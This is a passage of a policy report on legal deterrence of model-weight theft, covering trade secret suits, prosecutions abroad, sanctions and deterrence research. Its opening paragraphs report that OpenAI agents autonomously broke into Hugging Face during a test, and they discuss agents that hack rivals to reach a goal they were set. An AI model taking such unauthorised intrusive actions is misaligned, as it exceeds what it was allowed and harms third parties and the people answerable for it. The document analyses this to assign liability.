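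If an engineer tells an agent to fetch a rival's weights, knowing that it will have to break in, the case is easy, because the engineer has used the agent as a tool, much as an ordinary hacker uses a program. The case is uncertain when someone sets a goal, such as matching a rival's model, and doesn't ask how the agent will reach it. The threat of prison could make such a person more careful only if the law covers carelessness, which it mostly doesn't. *OpenAI's autonomous AI intrusion into Hugging Face*, a commentary by the British law firm Mishcon de Reya, identifies a possible gap in the United Kingdom's 1990 computer misuse law and raises the question of whether negligently or recklessly releasing a system that can cause such harm should be a crime.

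Prosecutors do not appear to have charged anyone over the Hugging Face intrusion. Hugging Face reported it to law enforcement, and an OpenAI spokesperson said OpenAI had also been in contact with law enforcement. Most of the known investigations have come from state attorneys general and a senator. Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI under consumer protection law (Kanchwala, *OpenAI Under Investigation Over Hugging Face Hack Tied To Cybersecurity Test*). In August, a coalition of 15 states demanded information from OpenAI (Iowa Attorney General, *Attorney General Brenna Bird Leads Coalition Demanding Transparency from OpenAI*, 2026). Senator Josh Hawley opened an inquiry in September (Kapko, *Hawley probes OpenAI over Hugging Face breach*, 2026).

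California sued OpenAI on November 16, 2026, alleging that it had misled and endangered the public. The suit is a civil case for unfair competition and public nuisance, so nobody faces prison in it. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* calls the Hugging Face hack "entirely foreseeable", which accuses OpenAI of carelessness rather than intent to hack. OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem that every major AI lab has identified, according to *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026).

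An earlier suit does rely on a hacking law. On September 29, the nonprofit Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology accused OpenAI of violating California's computer crime statute, which also allows civil claims. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026) reports that the suit cites a state law, in force since January 2026, that bars defendants from arguing that their AI "autonomously caused the harm". OpenAI calls the suit completely without merit. Even if the new law takes away that defense, the nonprofit may still have to prove what someone at the company knew, because it has alleged that OpenAI acted "knowingly and without permission".

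## What can a developer win in a civil suit?

A developer that learns of a theft can sue without waiting for a prosecutor. Under the Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 (DTSA), it can seek money and court orders that stop the thief from using the weights or passing them on. A court can issue such orders within days. A money award is a serious threat only to defendants who can pay it, so a company that runs a stolen model has more to fear from a suit than the engineer who copied it. But the company is also harder to sue successfully. Elon Musk's xAI quickly won an order against a former engineer, then lost its case against OpenAI, which he had planned to join.

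### What the Act offers

The owner of a trade secret can sue if the secret relates to a product or service used, or intended for use, in interstate or foreign commerce. Frontier weights should meet this condition as easily as they meet the same one in § 1832. Third parties harmed by misuse of a stolen model cannot sue under the Act, because they do not own the secret. The Attorney General can, but only for an injunction, a court order to do something or stop doing it. The U.S. Department of Justice's *1138. Civil Proceedings*, an archived guide for prosecutors, recommends such a suit to prevent further disclosure during a criminal investigation, or when the conduct does not warrant prosecution.

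A civil suit is easier to win than a prosecution because the standard of proof is lower and the developer does not have to prove that the thief meant anyone to profit. Someone who leaks weights on principle might escape conviction under § 1832 and still owe damages. The developer must still prove that it had a secret. In July 2026 the Ninth Circuit overturned a $40 million verdict for Comet Technologies, according to Law360's *9th Circ. Erases Comet's $40M Trade Secret Verdict*. The trial court had wrongly told jurors that the defendant had to prove that Comet's claimed secrets could be lawfully discovered or reverse-engineered.

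An injunction can forbid actual or threatened misappropriation and require steps to protect the secret, but it cannot stop a person from taking a job. Under § 1836 (govinfo), a court must base any conditions on a new job on evidence of threatened misappropriation and "not merely on the information the person knows". An engineer who remembers how a developer trained its model can therefore go to work for a rival, though a court may restrict that work if the engineer kept a copy of the weights.

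The developer has three years to sue from the day it discovered the theft, or should have discovered it with reasonable diligence. If the developer ignored an alert from its own monitoring software, the three years might have begun with that alert. Under the Act, continuing misappropriation counts as a single claim, so the deadline does not restart each day that a rival runs the stolen model.

### The first days after a theft

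A developer first has to preserve its logs and work out what the thief copied and where the copies went, because it cannot ask a court to secure copies it does not know about. *Protecting Trade Secrets in the AI Sector*, by Counihan, Damm and Solowiejczyk, advises AI companies to have lawyers and forensic experts on standby for this. The investigation can fail if monitoring software does not recognize the copying, as happened at Google when Ding copied documents.

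The developer would normally also call the FBI, which can search a suspect's home without warning. The case of Xuechen Li, one of xAI's first 20 employees, shows how a criminal investigation can accompany a civil suit. The Deep Dive's *xAI Seeks Emergency Order to Block Ex-Employee From Starting at OpenAI* reports xAI's allegation that Li copied confidential material about its Grok chatbot on July 25, 2025, days before resigning to join OpenAI. xAI says he took its entire source code. It sued him on August 28. Sarah Tishler writes in Beck Reed Riden's *The Black Box Problem in AI Trade Secret Litigation* that, by Li's account, FBI agents had searched his home, car and hotel room the day before and seized three phones, several computers and a flash drive.

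The next step is a temporary restraining order, which a judge can issue before either side has fully argued the case. Judge Rita Lin granted one against Li on September 2, five days after xAI sued. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Plaintiffs’ Motion for Temporary Restraining Order* (2025) gave Li three business days to hand over his personal devices and online accounts, so that examiners could find and delete xAI's files. He also had to list every place where he had kept them. Until xAI confirmed the deletion, he could not work on generative AI at OpenAI or any other competitor, or discuss the subject with their staff. Because xAI had asked the court to enforce Li's confidentiality agreement, it did not yet have to prove that each file was a trade secret.

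Such an order relies on the thief's cooperation, which a criminal investigation gives the thief good reason to withhold. Li's lawyer accepted that the judge would issue an order but objected that parts of it could force him to incriminate himself, according to Bloomberg Law's *Accused X.AI Code Thief Faces Civil Order, Criminal Probe* (2025). On September 9, Judge Lin ruled that Li had to attend questioning under oath but could refuse to answer particular questions. She also let xAI start collecting evidence from third parties immediately. Refusing to answer can hurt a defendant in a civil case, because the other side can ask the court to assume that the answer would have been damaging. But if someone had copied weights, the questions most likely to go unanswered would be where the copies are and who else has them.

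Even a quick court order takes much longer than a file transfer. Judge Lin's order came 39 days after the alleged copying, while two terabytes of weights would take about four and a half hours to send over a one-gigabit-per-second connection.

If the thief seems likely to ignore an order, the developer can ask for a seizure without notice. A judge may allow this only in "extraordinary circumstances", and the developer has to show, among other things, that:

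- an ordinary order would not work, because the thief would evade it
- the thief would hide or destroy the material if warned
- the thief actually has both the secret and the property to be seized
- the developer is likely to prove that the thief used improper means, or conspired to

Federal officers then take the property, and the court keeps it offline until a hearing, normally within seven days. If the seizure is wrongful, the developer has to pay for the damage. Seizure could work well against an engineer who keeps the weights on a drive at home. It would work badly if the engineer had rented storage from an innocent cloud company, because the company would not have used improper means. The developer would then need an ordinary injunction or the company's help.

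The developer should also write to the thief's new employer and to any website hosting the file, which makes it hard for either to claim ignorance later. But a dishonest recipient may respond to the warning by destroying evidence. None of these steps helps much once strangers have downloaded the weights.

### How much money, and from whom

A court can award the developer's actual loss, plus any gain to the thief not already counted in that loss. It can instead award a reasonable royalty, which is roughly what a license would have cost. The likely amount depends on what happened to the weights.

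| What happened | Developer's loss | Defendant's gain | Royalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| The thief copied the weights but never used or shared them | Little beyond the cost of investigating | Almost nothing | Probably none, because the Act ties royalties to disclosure or use |
| A rival ran them in secret | Lost sales, which may be hard to trace | Profits and perhaps the training costs it avoided | The price of a license |
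| The thief published them | Much of their commercial value | Little or nothing for the leaker | The price of a license, though nobody sells one that allows publication |

If the theft was willful and malicious, the court can raise the damages to as much as three times the original sum and add legal fees. Suppose a rival runs stolen weights for a year, costing the developer $30 million in profit and saving itself $100 million in training costs. If the court counts both, the damages are $130 million and can rise to $390 million. The rival would dispute the $100 million by arguing that the developer still has its model. Tripling matters much less if the developer catches the thief before any use, because the original damages would be close to zero.

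A developer cannot collect most of these sums from an individual. An engineer who owns $1 million can lose about $1 million and some future wages, whether the judgment is for $130 million or $390 million. In the formula for the expected penalty, a fine or damages award counts only up to what the defendant can pay. A leaker with few assets has even less to fear from either.

Losing a job may be a better deterrent. OpenAI withdrew its job offer to Li. For an engineer who takes files to get ahead at a rival, losing the job there cancels the gain from the theft, and it can happen long before any trial. Counihan and his co-authors advise companies hiring from competitors to have recruits certify that they are not bringing confidential material, so a recruit with stolen files may also have to lie to the new employer.

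### Suing the new employer

A large company can pay damages, and a court can order it to stop using a product built on stolen secrets. But the developer must connect the company to the theft, and xAI could not. Its suit against OpenAI, filed in September 2025, described eight employees who had left for OpenAI around the same time. Two of them, Li and Jimmy Fraiture, had allegedly copied source code. According to Tishler, xAI pointed out that several of the eight had talked to the same OpenAI recruiter over Signal, an encrypted messaging app, and had downloaded xAI material while negotiating their job offers.

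Judge Lin dismissed the suit in February 2026 but let xAI try again. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Beats X.AI Trade Secrets Lawsuit Over Ex-Staff, Code* (2026) quotes her as writing that xAI "does not point to any misconduct by OpenAI". xAI had not alleged that OpenAI received the files or made anyone's job depend on bringing them. In an earlier tentative ruling, she said that inferring use from one worker's conduct came very close to "imposing liability based on mere possession", according to Law360's *Judge Skeptical Of XAI's Claims In OpenAI Trade Secrets Suit*. California courts also reject the theory, accepted in some other states, that an employee in a similar new job will inevitably use the old employer's secrets.

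The court order against Li then hurt xAI's case against OpenAI. Because he never started work there, there was no basis for inferring that OpenAI had used anything he took. Tishler treats this as a warning about the sequence in which companies seek relief, but a developer whose weights are at risk should accept a weaker claim for damages, because keeping the thief and the file away from a rival matters more.

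xAI asked for six months to investigate, and Judge Lin refused because it should have done so before suing, as Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Denied Pause to Investigate in Tossed Suit Against OpenAI* (2026) reports. It filed a new complaint in March. In June she dismissed the case for good, finding that xAI had not shown that OpenAI induced Li to reveal secrets or that its engineers knew he might have done so, according to Claims Journal's *Judge Dismisses Musk’s xAI Trade Secret Lawsuit Against OpenAI* (2026).

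These rulings protect honest employers from being sued whenever a recruit turns out to have kept old files, but they also make it hard to sue dishonest ones, because most of the evidence of use is inside the company. A developer without that evidence can try to show that a competitor advanced too quickly to have done the work independently. In *WeRide v. Kun Huang* (2019), which Tishler discusses, a startup founded by a self-driving car company's former chief executive demonstrated advanced driving just ten weeks after another employee left that company. An expert testified that this would have been impossible without the company's code, and the court issued a preliminary injunction, which lasts until trial.

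That argument is weaker for AI models, since many companies release much better ones every few months. But once a court lets the developer inspect the rival's files, theft of weights should be easier to prove than theft of code or know-how, because a close match across billions of numbers could hardly be a coincidence. Persuading a court to allow that inspection is the difficult part. From outside, a developer might notice that a rival's model makes the same odd mistakes as its own, but distillation could produce the same resemblance.

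A developer that sues on suspicion alone may also have to pay the defendant's legal fees if it acted in bad faith. OpenAI accused xAI of suing in bad faith, but such awards are rare. In *Recoop v. Outliers* (2025), which Tishler also discusses, a federal judge in New York concluded that most courts require both a baseless claim and an improper motive.

Apple has done better against OpenAI, at least so far. In July 2026 it sued OpenAI, OpenAI's hardware startup io Products and two former Apple employees, one of them now OpenAI's chief hardware officer, over hardware trade secrets. OpenAI says it knows of no evidence that the complaint has merit. In October Judge Edward Davila said he was "highly likely" to grant Apple an injunction, according to AppleInsider's *OpenAI swears it won't use the Apple trade secrets* (2026). The defendants then agreed not to use Apple's confidential information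 and to let Apple's expert inspect copies of devices and accounts that held it. Davila approved the agreement on October 16, according to The Dispute Index's *Apple sues OpenAI over trade secrets taken by former employees* (2026), but no court has decided whether anyone took trade secrets. The trial is due in July 2027, according to AppleInsider's *Apple and OpenAI won't face off over trade secrets until July 2027* (2026). OpenAI may bring its own claims over the former employee who, it says, took OpenAI files to Apple.

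An evaluator's organization would be easier to sue than a new employer in one respect, because it receives the weights from the developer and signs a contract to protect them. If one of its staff secretly sells a copy, the organization might defeat a trade secret claim by arguing that the sale was no part of the person's job. It would still be liable for breaking a contractual promise to keep the weights secure. That liability gives its managers a reason to watch their staff, which a threat against individual evaluators does not. But a small nonprofit could not pay for the loss of a frontier model either, so a developer may want it to carry insurance.

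### What a whistleblower may disclose

Someone who finds evidence of a crime in a developer's secrets may have to reveal some of them to report it. Section 1833(b), which the DTSA added, gives that person immunity from criminal and civil liability under every federal and state trade secret law. The immunity covers confidential reports of a suspected violation of law to a lawyer or a federal, state or local official, as well as court documents filed under seal.

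Employers must mention the immunity in confidentiality agreements with employees and individual contractors. An employer that leaves it out can still sue the employee or contractor, but it cannot collect legal fees or the extra damages for willful theft from them.

A federal court in Pennsylvania granted the immunity for the first time in 2018, according to Winston & Strawn's *Immunity Granted for First Time Under Defend Trade Secrets Act*. A fired manager had sued for discrimination, and the employer counterclaimed that the manager had kept trade secrets and given some to a lawyer. The court held that the immunity covered this disclosure, which the manager had made under a court order.

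The immunity does not cover telling a journalist or warning researchers at another organization. Its wording also excludes foreign officials, so an evaluator who reported a concern to the UK's AI Security Institute could not rely on it. Because the purpose must be "solely" to report or investigate, a developer could argue that someone who also wanted to delay a product launch does not qualify.

The most important gap for AI safety is danger that breaks no law. Suppose an evaluator finds that a model gives real help with building a biological weapon, and the developer plans to release it anyway. If no statute forbids the release, the evaluator has no suspected violation to report and may be liable even for telling a federal official in confidence. New safety laws would narrow this gap because people could report violations of them. Until then, evaluators can ask for a contract that lets them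 report serious dangers to the government.

The immunity also covers only disclosure, and only under trade secret law. A developer might still sue for breach of a confidentiality agreement, and § 1833 preserves liability for unlawful access to material (text on govinfo). An evaluator who breaks into a restricted folder to gather evidence could therefore face charges under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act.

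## Can these laws reach thieves abroad?

US trade secret law covers many thefts committed abroad, but a court can punish only a person it has in custody or a company with money or customers within its reach. Prosecutors spent 14 years on charges against a Chinese state-owned company and dropped them a week into the trial. They did convict a Chinese intelligence officer, but only because he had traveled to Belgium, where he could be arrested. The US government has recently begun using sanctions, which require no arrest or trial. Sanctions threaten a company that needs American customers, investors or banks much more than a laboratory that a foreign state will support.

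### How far the statute extends

Courts normally presume that an act of Congress applies only inside the United States. Section 1837 overrides that presumption for the Economic Espionage Act, which applies to conduct abroad if the offender is a US citizen, a permanent resident or an organization formed under US law. It also applies to anyone else's conduct abroad if "an act in furtherance of the offense was committed in the United States". Linwei Ding, a permanent resident, could therefore have broken the Act even if he had copied Google's documents in Beijing.

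Most thefts of weights from American developers should involve an act in the United States. A spy in Shanghai whose recruit copies the file in San Francisco is clearly covered. A hacker in Moscow who makes a server in Virginia send out the file very probably is too. The laws leave a gap for weights that a developer stores abroad. Suppose a technician at a rented data center in Norway sells a copy to a company in Dubai, and nobody does anything in the United States to further the theft. Section 1837 would not apply, even though the victim is American. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act covers some foreign computers, but it would not apply if the technician had permission to open the file.

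In *Motorola Solutions v. Hytera* (2024), the Seventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for Illinois, Indiana and Wisconsin, held that Section 1837 also applies to civil claims under the Defend Trade Secrets Act. Hytera, a Chinese maker of two-way radios, had hired three engineers from Motorola in Malaysia, who brought thousands of confidential files with them. Hytera used the files to build radios that it sold around the world, and it argued that Motorola could not recover damages for sales outside the United States.

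The court held that Hytera had used the secrets in the United States by promoting the radios at American trade shows. Once it had done so, Motorola could recover for foreign sales too, without linking each sale to a trade show. The court upheld about $407 million in trade secret damages, two-thirds of which were extra damages for willful and malicious theft.

On this reasoning, a foreign company that promoted a stolen model to American customers could owe the model's owner its profits from every country. But the owner would still have to collect the money, and foreign courts may not enforce an American judgment. Hytera's American subsidiaries filed for bankruptcy within months of the original verdict.

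### Custody, evidence and service

An American court cannot begin a criminal trial without the defendant present, so someone indicted while abroad cannot be tried until they travel to the United States or another country hands them over. The United States has no extradition treaty with China or Russia, and neither country extradites its own citizens. A thief who stays in one of those countries can expect to avoid prison, but would risk arrest by taking a holiday, attending a conference or accepting a job in a country that cooperates with the United States.

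Evidence can be just as hard to get. A developer's logs may show who copied the weights, but the buyer's emails and servers are abroad. A 2018 Chinese law forbids people and organizations in China from giving evidence for foreign criminal proceedings without the government's approval. On November 30, 2026, the US government warned American companies that recent moves by Beijing had made it riskier for firms in China to comply with US law, according to KOAA's *Trump administration issues new warning to US companies about risks in China* (2026). The difficulty of getting evidence is a bigger problem for economic espionage cases than for ordinary trade secret theft cases, because prosecutors have to prove a link to a foreign government, which may hold the best evidence of that link.

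A company cannot be arrested, but it can be tried if it appears through its lawyers. To begin the case, prosecutors have to serve the company with a summons, which means delivering it in a way the rules accept. In the best-known prosecution of a foreign company for economic espionage, serving the summons alone took years.

### The Pangang case

*United States v. Pangang* concerned DuPont's process for making titanium dioxide, a white pigment used in paint and plastics. According to the indictment, Chinese officials made developing the process a priority in the early 1990s because Chinese companies could not develop an efficient one. The officials allegedly enlisted Walter Liew, the California engineer who was later sentenced to 15 years in prison, and he recruited DuPont employees who knew the process.

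In 2012 prosecutors also charged the alleged customer, Pangang Group Company, along with three affiliates and five individuals. Crowell & Moring's *DOJ Prosecution of Chinese State-Owned Enterprise for Trade Secrets Theft Offers Lessons* (2012) describes the indictment as the first of a Chinese state-owned enterprise under the Economic Espionage Act.

The Pangang companies first disputed the summonses. The federal rule then in force required prosecutors to mail a copy to an address in the United States, and the companies had none. Prosecutors tried serving an American affiliate instead, but the judge repeatedly ruled that this was not enough. In 2016, partly because of those rulings, the rule changed to allow service abroad by any means that gives notice. Prosecutors then delivered the summonses to the American lawyers who had been contesting service, and in 2018 the Ninth Circuit refused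 to overturn a ruling that this was valid.

The companies also claimed sovereign immunity, which protects foreign states and some of their agencies from other countries' courts. The Ninth Circuit rejected the claim in 2021. Sidley explains that the Foreign Sovereign Immunities Act protects a company only if the foreign state directly owns a majority of it, and the Chinese state owned the Pangang companies only indirectly. The Economic Espionage Act's definition of a foreign instrumentality is much broader. A theft that benefits a state-backed AI company could therefore count as economic espionage even if the company doesn't qualify for immunity.

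In a 2023 case about a Turkish bank, the Supreme Court held that the immunity statute does not apply to criminal prosecutions, but it left open whether older, judge-made rules might protect a state-owned company. The Pangang companies then claimed immunity under those rules. The Ninth Circuit rejected that argument in April 2025 because the companies had not shown that they did the work of a government agency. State ownership and control were not enough, according to IPWatchdog's *Ninth Circuit Says Group of Chinese Companies Indicted for Trade Secret Theft* (2025).

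The trial finally began on July 7, 2026. On July 13, the Justice Department moved to dismiss the charges with prejudice, meaning it cannot bring them again. Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley agreed the same day. The department gave no reason in its notice of dismissal. David Ryan, a lawyer quoted in Munger, Tolles & Olson's *David Ryan Quoted in MLex on DOJ’s Midtrial Dismissal* (2026), called it "highly unusual" for the government to conclude that it cannot proceed once such a case reaches a jury. Sidley points out that the government still had to prove decades-old cross-border conduct. Some of the alleged contracts dated from 1998.

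The rulings on service and immunity survive the dismissal. *US espionage prosecution of China's Pangang Group collapses, but caselaw endures* (Ritti, 2026) suggests that the case may be remembered more for them than for how it ended. A prosecutor who charged a state-owned AI company in California could probably rely on these rulings to avoid several years of argument.

But a company deciding whether to buy stolen weights would probably pay more attention to the result than to the legal arguments. The government won the main arguments over immunity and, after the rule changed, over service, but it convicted none of the four companies. The man who supplied them went to prison, but he lived in California, where the government could arrest him. Even a conviction after 14 years would have come too late to matter for an AI model, since newer models usually overtake it within a year or two.

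### The officer who went to Belgium

Xu Yanjun was an officer in the Jiangsu branch of China's Ministry of State Security, its main civilian intelligence agency. He sought out engineers at foreign aviation companies and arranged for them to visit China, supposedly to give talks. In 2017 a GE Aviation engineer gave a talk at a university in Nanjing. The FBI found out, and the engineer agreed to cooperate. Xu asked about GE's jet engine designs, then asked for a list of the files on the engineer's work computer, and finally asked to meet in Europe.

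Belgian police arrested Xu on April 1, 2018, and Belgium extradited him that October, making him the first Chinese intelligence officer extradited to the United States for trial. In 2021 a jury in Cincinnati convicted him of conspiring and attempting to commit economic espionage and theft of trade secrets, even though the plan had failed. A judge later sentenced him to 20 years in prison.

Xu was much closer to the Chinese state than the Pangang companies were, yet he was easier to convict. The FBI followed his plan while it was under way, so the evidence was recent and Americans held much of it. He also left China, which exposed him to arrest. Other officers can avoid that risk by meeting their sources in China, although this makes it harder to recruit people who will not travel there.

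Xu also served only about a third of his sentence, because the United States released him in November 2024 in a prisoner exchange that freed three Americans from China. A 20-year sentence is less of a deterrent to an officer who expects his government to bargain for him than to an engineer who steals for himself.

### Sanctions under the Protecting American Intellectual Property Act

The Protecting American Intellectual Property Act (PAIPA), in force since January 2023, can be used even if nobody is caught. It requires the president to sanction foreign people and organizations that knowingly took part in, or benefited from, significant theft of American trade secrets, if the theft poses a significant threat to national security, foreign policy or the economy. It also covers those that gave the theft significant support. The president must impose at least five of the sanctions listed in the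 Act on each organization.

The government did not use PAIPA for three years. According to King & Spalding's *U.S. Sanctions Foreign Companies and Executive for Brokering Trade Secrets* (2026), it imposed the first sanctions on February 24, 2026, against the Russian company Operation Zero, its owner and an affiliate in the United Arab Emirates. Operation Zero buys and resells tools for breaking into computers. The U.S. State Department's *Designation Of Russia-Based Zero-Day Exploits Broker And Affiliates* (2026) says that Peter Williams, an Australian, stole eight such tools from his employer, an American defense contractor, between 2022 and 2025.

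The Williams case is quite similar to an insider selling model weights, since the goods were digital, secret and potentially dangerous. Williams pleaded guilty in an American court, but his buyer was in Russia, where no prosecutor could reach it. Foley & Lardner's *What Every Multinational Should Know About … The First Use of Economic Sanctions* presents these sanctions as a way to fill that gap.

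The second round concerned AI. On October 19, 2026, the State Department sanctioned five Chinese organizations connected to Ding. Prokerala's *US sanctions five Chinese firms over AI theft* (2026) summarizes its reasons:

| Organization | Reason given |
|---|---|
| Zhisuan, Ding's startup | It knowingly engaged in or benefited from significant theft of trade secrets |
| MiraclePlus, the firm behind the startup program | It gave financial or other support connected to the theft, in the form of seed money for a stake in Zhisuan |
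| Two venture funds that MiraclePlus manages | Ownership or control links to MiraclePlus |
| A partnership wholly owned by one of those funds | Ownership or control links to MiraclePlus |

The sanctions are fairly severe. OFAC's *Protecting American Intellectual Property Act of 2022 (PAIPA) Designations* (2026), a notice from the Treasury office that administers sanctions, freezes the funds' property in the United States and prohibits transactions with them, except for importing goods. It bars American banks from lending any of them more than $10 million a year and Americans from investing significant amounts in their shares or debt. It also bars payments and currency trades under US jurisdiction. Existing partners have until January 19, 2027 to wind down certain dealings, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Over Google Trade-Secret Theft* (2026).

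PAIPA avoids the problem that led to Ding's acquittal on the economic espionage counts, because the State Department did not have to show that anyone meant to benefit the Chinese government, or prove anything to a jury beyond a reasonable doubt. The Justice Department is appealing that acquittal, according to ABC News' *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026).

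The lower standard makes sanctions quicker but mistakes more likely. The reasons reported by Prokerala do not include a finding that MiraclePlus knew it was funding stolen technology. An innocent investor could challenge the sanctions only after they had cut off its business, and an American court would probably defer to the government.

Sanctioning the investor, MiraclePlus, may still deter more theft than sanctioning Zhisuan, which seems to have had little left to lose. Ding advertised his experience with Google's systems in his application to MiraclePlus. Other investors now have a reason to ask such applicants what they took from their employers, and engineers have less reason to steal files if they can't use them to raise money.

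### The response to distillation

The government has also threatened sanctions against companies that copy a model's abilities by distillation. On April 23, 2026, the White House's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, sent federal agencies a memorandum, NSTM-4. In it he accused foreign entities, mainly in China, of using tens of thousands of proxy accounts to distill American models on an industrial scale, according to Asia Times. Bloomberg Government's *US Seeks to Halt US AI Model ‘Exploitation’ by Chinese Rivals* (2026) reported that he promised more information sharing between developers and more help in detecting distillation. On punishment, he wrote only that the government would work with industry on ways to hold offenders accountable.

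Three months later, a senior White House official publicly accused the Chinese company Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's Fable model to build Kimi K3 (Johnson, 2026, *White House accuses Chinese company of distilling Anthropic's Fable*). An accusation may embarrass a company, but it does not take away its customers or chips. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, argues in *AI Distillation Attacks* that NSTM-4 needs specific ways to hold distillers accountable and measures that address their access to advanced chips.

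A bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, the *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (H.R. 8283), would give the State Department 180 days to identify foreign companies that carry out "model extraction attacks". The department would publish their names for up to five years. A committee of agencies would have to vote on adding some of them to the Entity List, the Commerce Department's list of foreign parties that need a license to receive American technology. The president could also freeze their property in the United States.

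For sanctions purposes, the bill would settle some of the questions that make distillation hard to fit into trade secret law. Breaking terms of service that forbid using a model's answers to train another model would be enough. Officials could infer a company's purpose from the volume and timing of its queries, without seeing its training data. The bill also covers companies that resell access to customers in banned countries.

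The bill has "model theft" in its name but may not cover the theft of weights. Its opening section mentions weights, but its definition of an attack describes extracting a model's capabilities by querying it. A company that bought a copied weight file from an employee would not have queried the model. The two measures therefore mostly cover different conduct.

| | PAIPA | H.R. 8283, as introduced |
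|---|---|---|
| Copying the weights | Covered, if the theft is significant | Probably not covered |
| Distillation | Covered only if it counts as theft of trade secrets | Covered, if it breaks access controls or the terms of service, or uses false credentials |
| Sanctions | Required, with at least five measures for an organization | Optional, apart from the public list and the vote on the Entity List |
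| Status | In force | Not yet law |

The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill on April 22, one day before the White House issued NSTM-4 (Just Security, *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*). The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 8283, Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026) estimated that the bill would cost $35 million through 2031. It was still not law in mid-November, when Hansen's *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race* (2026) urged Congress to pass it. If Congress does not pass it before the current term ends on January 3, 2027, the sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

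### Who would fear sanctions?

Sanctions deter theft the way other expected penalties do, except that the government has to identify the company rather than convict it. Suppose a company would gain $100 million by using stolen weights. It earns $60 million a year from business that sanctions would end, expects them to last five years, and estimates a 50% chance of being identified. Its expected loss is 0.5 × 5 × $60 million, or $150 million, which is more than it would gain. If it earned only $10 million a year from that business, its expected loss would be $25 million, and the theft would be profitable on average.

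Hytera's case gives some evidence that losing access to markets can change a company's behavior. In April 2024 an American judge found Hytera in contempt for pursuing a related lawsuit in China, fined it $1 million a day, and barred it from selling two-way radios anywhere in the world. Hytera moved to withdraw the Chinese suit, and the appeals court suspended the ban after two weeks. In January 2025 the company pleaded guilty to conspiring to steal Motorola's secrets. The fine and the ban were court orders rather than sanctions, but they put similar pressure on Hytera, which had a worldwide business to protect.

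Losing access to chips may hurt AI companies more than losing customers. FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group that supports H.R. 8283, argues that distillation lets China get around controls on chip exports, because copying an American model's abilities takes less computing power than developing them. Placing a company that distills American models on the Entity List would restrict its access to the chips it still needs. But the threat is credible only if the government is willing to withhold chips. Representative Ted Lieu has criticized the administration for threatening sanctions over AI theft while allowing sales of high-performance chips to China, according to IIPLA's *Treasury Secretary Bessent Warns Chinese AI Firms of Sanctions*.

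A state-backed company may accept these consequences as a business expense. If its government replaces the lost $60 million a year, the expected loss in the example falls to zero. Operation Zero openly says the Russian government is a customer, and it paid Williams in cryptocurrency, which does not have to pass through an American bank.

The target's government can also make enforcement harder. China's commerce ministry responded to the October sanctions by promising unspecified "necessary measures", ABC News reported. Since 2021, Chinese law has also let companies sue those who help carry out some foreign sanctions against them. A bank or cloud provider with business in both countries may then be unable to obey one country's law without breaking the other's.

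Sanctions also depend on someone noticing the theft. If a company sells a model suspiciously similar to the developer's, the developer can investigate, and the company could lose customers if it is sanctioned. A military laboratory that uses stolen weights for its own research gives outsiders almost nothing to examine. Even if American intelligence discovered the theft, blocking the laboratory from selling the model abroad would have little effect if the laboratory never planned to sell it there.

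## Is there evidence that these laws deter?

There is very little direct evidence that trade secret law deters theft. Nobody can count the engineers who thought about copying a secret and decided not to, and many completed thefts go unnoticed. Research on other crimes supports the narrower claim that raising the chance of getting caught usually prevents more crime than lengthening the sentence. Insider trading is probably the closest well-studied comparison, since it also involves professionals misusing confidential information, and enforcement seems to change what people do there.

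### Why the chance of getting caught matters most

The criminologist Daniel Nagin, in *Deterrence*, refines the common view that the certainty of punishment deters crime more than its severity. Almost all the evidence for certainty concerns the chance of arrest, and it does not show that making prison more likely after an arrest has the same effect.

Testing whether longer sentences deter crime is difficult because crime rates also influence how harshly a state punishes. The better studies compare people who are alike except for the sentence they face. Under California's "three strikes" law, a third serious conviction could bring 25 years or more in prison. Helland and Tabarrok compared people who had two strikes with people who had one strike and had been tried for a second serious offense but convicted of a lesser crime. Arrest rates were about 20% lower in the group with two strikes. The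 threat of a third strike therefore deterred some crime, but the effect was small for such a severe penalty, and the extra imprisonment probably cost far more than the prevented crimes would have.

Lee and McCrary studied young people in Florida, where offenders move from juvenile courts to the harsher adult courts at 18. If harsher punishment deterred them, offending should have dropped suddenly at 18. The drop was tiny and statistically indistinguishable from zero. The study was carefully designed, but teenagers' behavior is weak evidence of how senior engineers would behave.

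Short sentences can deter if they are nearly certain. In a randomized trial that Nagin describes, people who owed court fines were much more likely to pay when the alternative was a brief, imminent stay in jail. He concludes that lengthening a sentence can deter if it is short but does little if it is already long. If he is right, raising the ten-year maximum for trade secret theft would add little deterrence, but replacing probation with a few months in prison might add more.

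The evidence on policing is stronger. Sherman and Weisburd randomly assigned some high-crime locations to receive about twice as much police patrol as others, and calls about crime fell by 6% to 13%. *Criminal Deterrence*, a review of the economics research by Chalfin and McCrary (2017), finds considerable evidence that crime responds to police and to good lawful jobs, but far less evidence that it responds to the severity of punishment.

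By contrast, one well-known result suggests that the threat of a longer sentence does deter crime. Italy released many prisoners early in 2006 on the condition that anyone who reoffended would also serve the rest of the old sentence. According to Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder that reviewed the study, each 10% increase in the prospective sentence was associated with 7.4% fewer convictions. However, prisoners with more time left to serve had also spent less time in overcrowded prisons, and they may have reoffended less because prison had done them less harm.

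### Do these findings apply to engineers?

Most of this research concerns street crime, and engineers should in some ways be easier to deter. The Minnesota House of Representatives notes, in a summary for legislators, that planned crimes are easier to deter than those arising from addiction or sudden emotion, and copying terabytes of weights takes some planning. Nagin also suggests that certainty matters partly because an arrest has its own consequences, such as disgrace and the loss of a career, whatever sentence follows, and AI engineers have unusually good careers to lose.

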